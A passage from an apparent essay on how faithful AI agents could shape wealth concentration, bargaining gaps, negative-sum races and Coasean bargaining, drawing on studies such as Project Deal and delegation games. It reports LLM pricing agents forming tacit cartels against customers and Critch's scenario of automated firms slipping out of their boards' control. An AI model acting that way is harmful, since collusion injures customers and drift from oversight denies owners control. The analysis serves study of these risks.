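The same is true of family fortunes. People can already set up trusts that leave money to their descendants without letting them spend it quickly, and AI systems may be better than human trustees at sticking to a policy. But if an heir wants to sell the family's robot factories and spend the money, it is unclear whom a faithful system should serve. The heir is a living principal with a clear wish, but the system may be bound by the instructions of the dead person who set up the trust. If the law gives those instructions priority,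 careless heirs will no longer be able to break up family fortunes.

US law generally requires charitable foundations to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets a year. A foundation that spends the minimum and earns a 6 per cent return grows by about 1 per cent a year. If full automation made returns of 30 per cent possible, as it might, the rule would hardly slow the foundation's growth, which would be about 25 per cent a year.

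Inheritance becomes more important for everyone except the very richest. Young people today can save part of their wages even if their parents leave them nothing. Without wages, a child's wealth depends on how much her parents have and how much of it they pass on. Trammell and Patel warn that a family that spends its capital would have essentially no way to recover. If parents also live much longer and keep their wealth until they die, their children could be poor for most of their lives and very rich for the last few decades. If the richest people never die, their fortunes never pass to heirs who might spend them.

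Governments could still tax large fortunes, and a high enough tax would cancel the difference in growth rates. Because that difference recurs every year, offsetting it requires something that can also apply every year, such as a tax, rather than occasional losses from wars or careless heirs.

### When growth reaches physical limits

No fortune can grow exponentially forever. At 9 per cent a year, the owner's wealth would be 8,100 times as large after a century and 66 million times as large after two. Eventually there would be no room for more factories or solar panels.

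Trammell and Patel expect that point to be a long way off. They think the share of world income paid for natural resources could stay low for a long time before rising towards 100 per cent as factories and solar panels fill the world. Land away from cities is still cheap. The median American house price, about $411,000, buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Most of an ordinary home's value comes from the building or from being near other people, so a homeowner has only a small stake in natural resources, which may eventually be the main source of income.

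Wealth could keep concentrating even after the limit is reached. If everyone then spent exactly what they earned, nobody would need to sell anything, and each group's share of wealth would stay fixed. In the example, if the limit came after 25 years, the owner would hold 67 per cent, the savers 32 per cent and the workers 1 per cent. But the return falls as new capital adds less and less to output, as in Ramsey's model. People who found the lower return too small a reward for waiting would sell their land and machines to more patient people.

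The limit also gives people a reason to hurry, because shares may freeze once the last unclaimed resources are gone. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, which could put people who want to reflect first at a disadvantage. Others may claim a galaxy while they are still deciding how to use it.

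## Measuring what a better AI agent is worth to its principal

The projections so far assumed that everyone had an equally good AI. If the owner's AI is better than everyone else's, the owner can also gain on wages, rents and everyday purchases. The *agent gap* is the difference in quality, number or availability between the AI agents of two principals. Researchers can measure its value by giving the same person a strong agent in one market and a weak one in another, then comparing what she ends up with in each.

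### Three ways in which agents differ

*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap into availability, quality and quantity. Availability is whether someone can use an agent at all. An agent may be illegal in her country, cost too much or work badly in her language. Even with access to a capable model, she needs software that lets it operate other programs, and somebody has to set that software up.

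*Quality* covers how well an agent reasons, how fast and reliably it works, which tools it can use and how it tends to behave. These can vary separately. A tenant's agent might reason as well as her landlord's but lack the database of recent rents that the landlord pays for. Whether a behaviour helps also depends on the job. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service.

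*Quantity* is how many agents a principal can run. A landlord could have fifty agents try out different offers in simulation while the tenant's only agent drafts a reply. Several weaker agents sometimes outperform a single stronger one, so quantity can partly make up for lower quality. But nearly identical agents soon duplicate one another's work, so adding more helps much less.

Earlier technologies also spread unevenly, but AI agents can compete with each other directly. A tenant can lose money if her landlord gets a better negotiating agent, whereas a neighbour's better washing machine does her no harm.

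### Project Deal

The most realistic test of agent quality is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), because it used real people and their own belongings. For a week in December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell on their behalf. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone.

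Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people later met to exchange the goods. Participants learned which market was real, and which models had represented them, only after completing a survey.

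The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. Researchers usually want it below 5 per cent.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 3.0% |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 1.5% |
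| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 37.8% |

The mean price was $20.05, so the better model was worth about 13 per cent of the price to a seller and 12 per cent to a buyer. Some differences were much larger. The same buyer paid $38 for one person's broken folding bicycle when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

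People's instructions about how to bargain made no clear difference. Sellers who told their agents to be aggressive got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more to begin with. Once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices, the $6 difference was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who told their agents to bargain hard didn't pay less.

People with the weaker model, Haiku, mostly failed to notice their disadvantage. They rated the fairness of individual deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 is perfectly balanced, and people with Opus rated theirs at 4.05. Twenty-eight participants had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, and ranked the goods they had bought and sold in each. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. A disadvantage would be even harder to spot in an ordinary market, where people see only the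 deal their own agent made and cannot compare two outcomes.

But the sample was too small to show that people don't notice the difference. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest tendency to notice. The price estimates include only items that sold, and Anthropic warns that they may overstate the effect if Opus agents were better at finding promising trades.

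The participants were also volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues in a market that gave them little reason to exploit each other. A business that profits from other people's weak agents might do more harm. But second-hand goods leave more room for haggling than most purchases do, and an agent can do little about fixed prices, such as those in a supermarket.

### Bargaining between other models

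An earlier experiment also found that weaker agents got worse deals, though its models are now old. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents negotiate over electronics, vehicles and property. The seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Compared with negotiations where both sides used DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, a weaker seller's agent lowered the average price by 7 to 14 per cent, while a weaker buyer's agent raised it by 1 to 2 per cent.

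A small change in price can cause a large change in profit. If a car costs the seller 80 and normally sells for 100, a price 14 per cent lower cuts the profit from 20 to 6. Weak agents also broke their instructions. The small model Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in nearly 12 per cent of cases. A faithful AI could make such mistakes too, because they result from a lack of skill rather than a lack of loyalty.

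Buyers' agents bargained less hard when they had large budgets, and their discounts were almost 9 percentage points smaller than those won by agents with the smallest budgets. A rich principal might therefore do better by not telling her agent how much she can afford.

The value of an upgrade depends on the other side, and this is clearer with newer models. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity of goods and a total payment, and only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The table shows the buyer's share of the *surplus*, the combined profit that the two sides can divide, for two OpenAI models.

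| | Seller uses GPT-5.2 | Seller uses GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer uses GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 52.3% |
| Buyer uses GPT-5-mini | 35.2% | 41.9% |

Upgrading from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raises a buyer's share by 10.4 percentage points against the weaker model and 2.7 points against the stronger one. The same upgrade raises a seller's share by 6.7 points against the weaker buyer and 14.4 points against the stronger one. If both sides upgrade, the buyer's share falls by only 4 points, so much of each side's advantage disappears. Both can still benefit if the upgrades increase the total surplus they capture. Before counting the cost of delay, the strongest models in the study captured 98.9 per cent of the available surplus and the weakest captured 91.0 per cent.

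Liang and Xu also found that the more capable model doesn't always win when the two models come from different companies. Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini-3-Pro took 67 per cent when it bought from the other two flagships. Someone who chose a negotiator by its general test scores could therefore choose badly.

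How much each side stood to lose with every extra round mattered more than the choice of model. The experimenters told both agents these amounts. In negotiations between one company's models, buyers got about 67 per cent of the surplus when they lost little from delay and the seller lost a lot, and about 26 per cent when the reverse was true. This limits how much a better agent can help a poor person. A worker who must take a job this week bargains from a weak position even if her agent is better than the employer's.

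### The skill of instructing an agent

Two people with the same model can also get different results because one gives it better instructions. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, asked people to write instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, leaving $4,000 to divide. Everyone wrote instructions for both roles and could test them as often as they liked. Their bonuses depended on how much their agents won, so they all had the same goal.

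The abstract of *Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that when similar AI agents negotiated with identical goals, results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves. It calls the ability to get an agent to pursue one's own goals *machine fluency*. Measured traits of the people instructing the agents, such as personality, explained about 17 per cent of the variation, though the agents could learn about these traits only from the instructions.

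*Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, eLLMo's summary of the study, reports that about 73 per cent of the variation in how the agents divided the money depended on who had written the instructions. It also reports that 35 per cent of deals between people split the surplus evenly, compared with 14 per cent of deals between agents. eLLMo sells simulated buyers based on carefully written instructions, so it has a commercial interest in showing that instructions matter.

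Imas and colleagues found that better models made little difference, whereas Anthropic found that the model mattered and the bargaining instructions didn't. This may be because the two studies collected instructions differently. In the car experiment, each person had to write a whole negotiating strategy. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed everyone and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions, which probably gave people with little machine fluency much of the help they needed. Anthropic also mainly tested whether aggressive instructions helped, and aggression may not be what makes instructions good. After a 2025 international negotiation competition between AI agents, the researcher Michelle Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that cold or ruthless agents had tended to do worse.

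Better AI could therefore shrink the part of the agent gap that comes from machine fluency, because an agent that asks good questions and works out its own strategy needs less from its principal. The principal still has to know what she wants. For example, one of Anthropic's volunteers ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

### What happens to people without an agent

A better agent doesn't necessarily harm everyone else, because it can find trades that people would have missed. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Choose Your Agent* with 243 people in groups of three. Players traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help, in random order. An advisor suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved on the player's behalf. Players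 decided each turn whether to use the help.

Groups with access to a delegate achieved about 62 per cent of the possible gains from trade, compared with 54 per cent for people without AI. The researchers attributed 51 per cent of the improvement to players who let the delegate make at least one offer, and 49 per cent to players who never did. The second group was smaller, so its members gained more on average. The delegates proposed larger and less even swaps than people usually do, and the people who received these offers benefited.

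This evidence is suggestive but not strong. After correction for multiple comparisons, neither the improvement for whole groups nor the gain for non-users was statistically significant. The figures for people without AI came from an earlier study, and players chose whether to delegate, so users and non-users may have differed in other ways. Chip trading also leaves a lot of room for both sides to gain, unlike negotiating the price of a car once the sale is agreed, when every extra dollar for one side comes from the other.

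Sellers also respond when their customers get agents. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) simulated a car-rental market in which AI models played the renters, their assistants and six competing sellers. Each rental had a daily rate and two extra charges, one that a renter could avoid by refuelling the car herself and one that an assistant could cancel online. Half the renters received assistants.

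When sellers kept their old terms, renters with assistants saved $13.7 a day. When sellers could adapt, they raised the daily rate and reduced the extra charges, and the saving fell to $8.7. About $5 of this came from cheaper rentals. The rest came from renters getting a car at all, since those without assistants sometimes failed to finish a booking and had to take taxis. Sellers had little reason to change their terms in ways that would remove that part of the saving.

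Economists have warned that people without assistants may pay for everyone else's savings, because sellers raise the basic price for all if half the customers avoid a charge. In the simulation, sellers raised the daily rate by $4.4 but also cut the charges that unassisted renters used to pay. These renters' spending rose by only $0.4 a day, which was indistinguishable from zero. When fixed rules replaced the AI models, sellers raised the daily rate by $9.6, and unassisted renters lost $3.6 a day.

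Real customers may fare worse than the simulated ones. The simulated renters read the small print on 82.5 per cent of days, but in a study cited by Huang and Xiao, between 0.1 and 1 per cent of online shoppers opened a licence agreement. Sellers can probably earn more from hidden charges when hardly anyone reads about them. Across seven versions of the simulation, people without assistants tended to fare worse where sellers relied more on such charges.

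### How to run a test

To measure what a better agent is worth, an assessor should change only the agent and keep the same goods, instructions and limits on what each side will accept. She should fill in a table like the one for the two OpenAI models, with a strong and a weak agent on each side. An upgrade tested against only one opponent could look nearly worthless or very valuable.

She should also test each agent as both buyer and seller. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of negotiation tests, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.136 higher on surplus as a seller than as a buyer, while the difference for GPT-5.4 was 0.033. She should assign agents to people at random, because if people chose their own, the richest or most skilled might choose the best ones, and the comparison would mix their advantages with the agent's.

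The main outcome should be the principal's surplus, which for a buyer is what the item is worth to her minus what she pays, or zero if the negotiation fails. Suppose a lamp is worth €30 to a buyer. One agent buys it for €20 in all ten attempts, for a total surplus of €100. Another pays only €17 but fails to reach a deal in four of the ten attempts, for a total of €78. An assessor who looked only at the prices of completed deals would rate the second agent higher. Zhu, Sun and colleagues observed something similar with GPT-4o-mini, which made the highest profit per sale but completed too few sales to do well overall.

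With real goods, the assessor has to find out what each item is worth to the principal. She can ask beforehand for the highest price each buyer would pay and the lowest each seller would accept. In a laboratory she can assign the values herself, as in the chip game, but she then learns less about how well an agent understands a real person's wishes. She should also subtract the cost of running the agent. If a better model gained its principal about $2.50 more per deal but cost $3 more per deal to use, the principal would be worse off.

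People's satisfaction with an agent is a poor measure of the surplus they get from it. In the chip game, 44 per cent of players said they would choose the advisor if they played again and only 19 per cent the delegate, although groups gained most with the delegate. Many wanted to stay in control. This preference deserves some weight, since control can be valuable in itself, but it doesn't measure how much money people gave up to keep control.

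Measuring only surplus can also miss harm to the principal. An agent might get a good price by revealing its principal's medical history or agreeing to something she never authorised. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) points out that an agent could close every deal and still violate all its duties to its principal. The benchmark makes agents comparable by using a scripted opponent that responds to their moves and disclosures according to fixed rules.

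Testing an agent against a scripted opponent helps isolate what the agent contributes, but it can't show how a market adapts. The assessor therefore also needs a test in which sellers can change their prices and terms, and she should track people without agents too. In the car-rental simulation, a test with sellers who couldn't adjust would have overstated the long-run saving by more than half. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) likewise assesses AI shoppers by what buyers and sellers gain, using equivalent fees presented in different ways.

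### What a gap could cost in the example society

Suppose that, before automation, employers and shops in the example society have agents like Opus and workers have agents like Haiku. If the gap were as costly as in Project Deal, a worker would sell her labour for 13 per cent less and pay 12 per cent more for what she bought. Her wage would fall from 0.65 to about 0.56, and her total income would buy only what 0.53 bought before. That is more than a fifth below her starting point of 0.68, so the society would fail the floor test even if nobody lost a job.

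This is close to a worst case for a gap of that size, because it assumes that every wage and price is open to individual bargaining. A weak agent costs its principal nothing at a shop that charges everyone the same. An employer who offers 13 per cent too little may also lose workers to a competitor. If wages stayed the same and prices rose by only 2 per cent, as they did for weak buyers in the 2025 experiment, the worker's income would be worth about 0.67.

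After automation, workers no longer have wages to bargain over, but better agents could still raise the return on capital. In the earlier example, the owner saved 90 per cent of a 10 per cent return. If a better agent permanently raised that return to 11 per cent, the owner's wealth would grow by 9.9 per cent a year instead of 9. With continuous compounding, as in the earlier formula, the fortune after 50 years would be exp(0.009 × 50), or about 1.57, times as large as originally projected. Overpaying for purchases because of a worse agent costs people a similar amount each year, but the loss from lower investment returns compounds.

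### Whether agent gaps will close

Cheap agents may soon be good enough for many tasks. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest models signed a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. Mid-range models did so in 0.6 per cent, and the strongest never did. Someone who mainly wants to avoid a money-losing contract therefore gains almost nothing by paying for more than a mid-range model. In Huang and Xiao's simulation, assistants running on a compressed model small enough for a good home computer helped renters cancel an unwanted charge in time on 97 per cent of rentals.

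But an agent that avoids bad contracts can still lose out to a better one. GPT-5-mini is one of the mid-range models that hardly ever accepted a loss-making contract, yet it consistently got a smaller share than GPT-5.2. When the amount to divide is fixed, an agent's share depends on how it compares with its opponent. Improving everyone's agent therefore doesn't close the gap if the best agents improve just as fast.

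Companies also have commercial reasons to offer agents of different quality. Sharp and colleagues expect these companies to attract users with cheap basic agents and charge more for better planning, greater reliability or large numbers of agents. They think this will probably lead to wide access to basic agents and continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

As with investment research, pricing by computing power favours principals who can spread the cost over larger sums. Suppose it costs €20,000 to develop a negotiating strategy that moves rents by 1 per cent. A landlord with a thousand flats at €1,400 a month would gain €168,000 a year. A tenant with an equally good strategy would save €168 a year, so only the landlord has a reason to pay for one.

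Access to basic agents is widening in late 2026. In September, Meta introduced a personal agent that it describes as "built for everyone" and that asks its user before each purchase, as Huang and Xiao note. But in August, Sharp and colleagues found that truly capable agents were still difficult to use. The software that turns a model into an agent was new and complicated, and only a few providers had good versions. Users of downloadable models do not depend on a provider, but they need their own computers and engineers.

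Companies that control other software can also weaken an agent, whatever model it uses. In the car-rental simulation, requiring customers to cancel by phone reduced assisted renters' success from 97 to 13 per cent. If a landlord's website blocks agents, subscribing to a better model won't help a tenant use the site.

Developers can create a different gap by releasing a model to selected customers first, or by keeping it for themselves. Others then can't close the gap by paying more. The effect depends partly on how long the gap lasts. If better access raised an investor's annual return by 1 percentage point for six months before everyone else caught up, the investor's wealth would end up less than half a per cent larger. A permanent lead, or a short one that lets its holder take something others can never get back, would matter far more. Gaps could also form between countries, because governments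 might let developers export only weaker versions of their agents.

An assessor should compare the inequality between agents with the inequality that exists without them. Today a landlord may have a lawyer while the tenant has none. If both get agents and the landlord's is better, the tenant may still be at less of a disadvantage than before. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents is more troubling than existing kinds, and suggests that agents could reduce the power online platforms have over their users. Two possible corrections are to provide public baseline agents and to pair agents of similar ability. Their value depends on whether people need an agent that avoids serious mistakes or one that can compete with a stronger opponent.

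## Checking for losses that every principal would rather avoid

A landlord with a better negotiating agent gains roughly what the tenant loses, but negative-sum competition leaves everyone worse off than necessary. Carlsmith distinguishes it from competition that some parties win because of what they value. Everyone in a negative-sum contest has a reason to agree to stop, whereas a party whose values give it an edge, or that simply likes conflict, may have none. Carlsmith considers the negative-sum problem the easier one, though he admits that coordinating is hard in practice. An assessor therefore has to check whether faithful AI systems would reach agreements to stop such contests and keep them.

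### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a precise way to check for losses that every principal would rather avoid. In a *delegation game*, several principals each have one AI agent, and only the agents act. Each combination of actions has a payoff for every agent and every principal. An agent is perfectly faithful if it ranks the outcomes exactly as its principal does.

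Suppose two firms each earn a profit of 10. Each firm's agent can run an advertising campaign that costs 6 and takes 8 in profit from the other firm.

| | B holds back | B campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 10, B 10 | A 2, B 12 |
| A campaigns | A 12, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

A earns 2 more by campaigning, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Two faithful and skilful agents therefore both campaign, and the firms earn 8 between them, the lowest total in the table. Two agents that ignored their instructions and did nothing would have earned them 20. But neither firm can avoid this loss by switching to a lazier agent on its own, because it would then earn 2 instead of 4.

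The loss can be almost as large as the game allows. In the table, a firm's payoff ranges from 2 to 12, a span of 10, and the campaigns cost each firm 6. If a campaign cost 7.9, each agent would still run one, because it would gain its firm 0.1. Each firm would then lose 7.9 out of a range of 8.1, or 98 per cent. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this proportion can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, even when every agent is perfectly faithful and makes no mistakes.

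They also prove an upper limit on the loss. It adds up separate terms for unfaithful agents, for individual mistakes and for failures to work together, plus a remainder that depends on how the agents weigh one another's interests. If the agents are faithful, make no mistakes and weigh everyone's payoffs as the principals would, the limit is

average loss per principal ≤ (1 − C) × (w* − w₀)

Here w* is the best possible average payoff and w₀ is the average payoff in the worst equilibrium, meaning the worst outcome from which no agent would gain by changing only its own action. C measures how well the agents cooperate, from 0 to 1. For the two firms, w* is 10 and w₀ is 4, so each firm loses up to 6 if C is 0, up to 3 if C is 0.5 and nothing if C is 1. The agents are already perfectly faithful, so these losses can't be reduced by making them more faithful.

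The outcome also depends on how much weight the agents give each firm's profit. Suppose they could also agree on a joint campaign that earned A 13 and B 5. If they counted A's profit twice, they would choose the campaign, because it would score 31 and holding back would score 30. No alternative would be better for both firms, but their total profit would be 18 instead of 20. Perfect cooperation gets the principals to an outcome that they can't all improve on, but it doesn't guarantee the best total or a fair split.

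### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch gives a much larger example in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his story, companies buy software to manage their staff and make business decisions, and companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies in materials, construction and utilities start trading mainly with each other, forming a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it. Goods are cheap and the former staff get generous retirement packages, so it is hard to show in court that the companies do any harm. Even board members can't tell whether their companies still serve people. The web eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

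Critch retells the story with software that replaces engineers before managers, and then with banks that automate to keep up. Each version ends the same way, because competition pushes whoever is left into automating next. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. The group will probably get there even if one person wanders off and someone else takes the lead. Correcting one company's AI would therefore change little, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

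In the comments, Christiano asked why any of these companies would maximise production if its AI served its shareholders. A faithful AI would automate and expand just as quickly, but it would spend the proceeds as the owners wished. If oxygen were running out, it would work as hard to secure oxygen as it had to build factories. Christiano concluded that the systems in the story fail their owners in the ordinary way, and that the story is risky exactly to the extent that they do.

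Critch replied that the boards themselves give up control. At first, each automated chief executive checks in with its board regularly. This slows the company down, so the board tells it to check in less, even after the executive warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust law. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, so small losses can compound. If each decision preserved 99.99 per cent of a board's control, 10,000 decisions would leave it with 37 per cent.

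Christiano called this a central example of misalignment, because the system keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting away from what they want. He has to assume that AI systems can follow their owners' real wishes without constant checking and without becoming much slower, and that they hand back control when asked. Critch has to assume that a faithful system would obey an order to stop checking in, that the boards can't reverse the order later, and that neither companies nor governments agree on a limit.

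Another commenter doubted that last assumption, arguing that honest AI advisers would tell the leaders of the most powerful countries that they were about to die along with everyone else, and that those few governments could force a slowdown. Critch still saw at least a 10 per cent chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out. A different commenter imagined leaders who overrate their AI's military judgement. The AI recommends automatic retaliation in good faith, and a war starts too quickly for anyone to stop it. The reply was that an AI capable enough to run a war should also be able to forecast that risk.

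Christiano is right about Critch's extinction story, because a system that uses up its owners' oxygen isn't faithful. But a milder version is still possible, because a faithful system can warn board members that they will regret an order and then carry it out. If "campaign" in the two-firm table means "stop checking in", both boards lose oversight they would have liked to keep, although neither system has disobeyed.

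It also matters whether the system serves the shareholders or only tries to raise the share price. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, or by ruining a competitor whose shares she also owns.

### Races for weapons and for space

Besides arms races, Carlsmith gives the example of a race to settle the universe, in which each party uses up resources to arrive sooner although all would prefer to go more slowly.

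A standard model of contests shows how the waste grows with the number of competitors. Suppose n equally capable parties compete for a prize worth V, and each party's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. A party that spends x while the others together spend X ends up with

Vx/(x + X) − x

It gains by spending more until VX/(x + X)² equals 1. If everyone spends the same amount, X is (n − 1)x, so each party spends V(n − 1)/n² and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of 100:

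| Parties | Spending by each | Total wasted | Left for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

Equally good AI for everyone doesn't reduce the waste, since it only helps each party find its best level of spending. The result also counts against dividing power very widely, because more powerholders waste more if they race for something nobody owns yet, though they can also gain more from shared projects. They could avoid all of this waste by agreeing on equal shares before the race begins. Christiano made a similar point to Critch. He thought the most obvious ways competition would do harm were a space race with insecure property rights or a war between blocs that save at different rates, and he wanted more discussion of treaties that could prevent these.

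### Cooperation at other people's expense

Ending a contest can hurt people outside it. Suppose "campaign" in the two-firm table means "cut prices". If both firms keep their prices high, they earn 20 instead of 8. But as long as the lower prices still cover costs, customers would have gained at least those 12 units from the cuts, so the contest is negative-sum only if one leaves out the customers.

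Pricing agents can reach high prices without making any agreement. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) traces the concept of *algorithmic collusion*, in which independent pricing programs learn to keep prices above the competitive level, to around 2015. The prospect of a price war can hold such prices in place. Suppose the two firms set prices again and again, and each keeps its price high until the other cuts. A firm that cuts earns 12 once and then 4 in every later round, while a firm that holds back earns 10 each time. If d is the weight an agent gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's, holding back pays when

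10/(1 − d) ≥ 12 + 4d/(1 − d)

This simplifies to d ≥ 0.25. An agent that can change its prices every minute has almost no reason to discount the next round, so it easily meets this condition.

Researchers have observed this in simulations. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Calvano and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that fairly simple learning algorithms can arrive at such prices. Fish and colleagues later demonstrated collusion among language models in experiments, though *Who Should Know What?* (2026) notes that the results were sensitive to changes in the prompt. Collusion can take other forms. *Institutional AI* (2026) reviews a simulation in which language models running firms divided up a market without communicating directly. It also cites a study in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping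 agents.

It is unclear how often this would happen in real markets, where agents differ more. In the model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) reports the opposite problem, with agents undercutting each other until they sold below cost. But it also cites Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business competition in which leading AI models formed what amounted to price cartels. An agent that faithfully maximises its owner's profit has no reason of its own to protect customers from high prices. Delta Airlines has announced that generative AI already sets some of its domestic fares.

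### Negotiating the losses away

The most hopeful reply is that faithful agents will make bargaining so cheap that principals can negotiate such losses away. The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could make a deal that left both better off, without a regulator. *Transaction costs* prevent such deals. These are the costs of finding the other people affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could do this kind of work for very little money. Obadia (2026) goes further, writing in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA that AI is already "collapsing" these costs.

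For instance, the two firms could sign a contract under which a firm that campaigns pays the other 3. Campaigning alone would then earn 9 instead of 12, which is less than the 10 from holding back. If the other firm campaigned, holding back would earn 5 and campaigning would earn 4. Each agent would therefore hold back whatever the other did, and neither firm would ever have to pay.

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, imagines such deals in daily life. He describes a parent whose child has asthma. Her agent puts a high price on driving a diesel truck down her street, and the delivery company's agent either pays or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the price drops to zero. The agents of 10,000 residents could also instantly form a coalition and name a single price for letting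 a factory increase its emissions.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents can use resources efficiently when the rules suit the problem. *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) reports that simulated auctions among AI models achieved 99.2 per cent of the best possible welfare at a typical equilibrium and 98.8 per cent at an unfavourable one. But an auction has an organiser who sets the rules and makes the winner pay, which arms races and competition for unclaimed galaxies lack.

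### What cheap bargaining leaves unsolved

Faithful agents have reasons to hide information. Suppose a factory would gain 70 from running a night shift, and its neighbour has a right to quiet. The noise would cost the neighbour either 20 or 60, with equal odds, and only the neighbour's agent knows which. A deal is worthwhile in both cases. The factory's agent could offer 61, which the neighbour would always accept, and earn 9. Or it could offer 21, which the neighbour would accept half the time, and earn 49 when it succeeds, or 24.5 on average. So it offers 21, and half the time a worthwhile deal fails even though bargaining costs nothing. Asking the neighbour's agent for the true figure wouldn't help, because a faithful agent would say 60 either way.

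A third party that fixed the price at 65 would solve this problem. But if the noise might cost the neighbour more than the factory gains, no fixed price works every time. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that in such cases no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. Agents may be able to reveal more than people can. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that two sides could commit their agents in advance to ask every permitted question and disclose only the relevant answers. This works better for facts that an agent can verify, such as a company's parental leave policy, than for how much someone minds noise.

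A single person can also hold up a deal that needs everyone's consent. Krier proposes that homeowners facing a developer each state the lowest price they would accept, and that software turn these figures into one offer with a common price. He argues that overstating one's figure only risks losing the deal. That is true for most owners, but if everyone must agree, the most demanding owner sets the common price. Suppose nine owners would accept 5 each and the tenth needs 20. Honest answers then give a price of 20 each, or 200 in total. If the developer would pay up to 250, the tenth owner gains by asking for 25. Krier's further safeguard is to tax people on the value they claim, so that exaggerating raises their tax.

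Agreements also need someone to enforce them. If the delivery company refuses to pay the street's fee, Krier says, a court must be able to make it pay. But no outside body can enforce a contract against the state. Krier cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later. He hopes that public records and automated audits would give them more to lose by breaking such promises, but that is weaker than being able to stop them. Two rival countries can write a treaty with penalties as easily as two firms can write a contract, but neither country may be able to enforce the penalties. Easier bargaining therefore helps least with arms races, where the potential losses are among the largest.

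Easier transactions can also create new losses. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of AI-written job applications. Each applicant gains by sending more of them, but employers then have more to sort through and find it harder to pick the right person. Charging for each application might lead applicants to send fewer. Easier bargaining also helps firms that want to raise prices together. Customers could form their own coalition, but only if they have agents and can go without what the firms sell.

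Bargaining doesn't work for people who can't take part in it or against threats that leave nothing to negotiate. Krier accepts that the state would still have to stop someone who wanted to release a pathogen.

Even a bargain that includes everyone starts from what people already own and what the law allows them to do. In the example society, suppose the owner wants a private airstrip and would pay up to 1 unit a year for it. Each of the 60 workers would demand 0.03 a year to put up with the noise, but could pay only 0.01 to prevent it. If the workers have a right to quiet, the owner would have to pay them 1.8 in total, so he doesn't build. He does build if he has a right to make noise, because the workers can offer him only 0.6 to stop. In both cases, no further deal would be better for everyone, so both outcomes pass the efficiency test. Krier acknowledges the problem and calls the initial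 allocation of rights a constitutional choice. For questions such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would give each person an equal vote, regardless of wealth.

### What mediators can add

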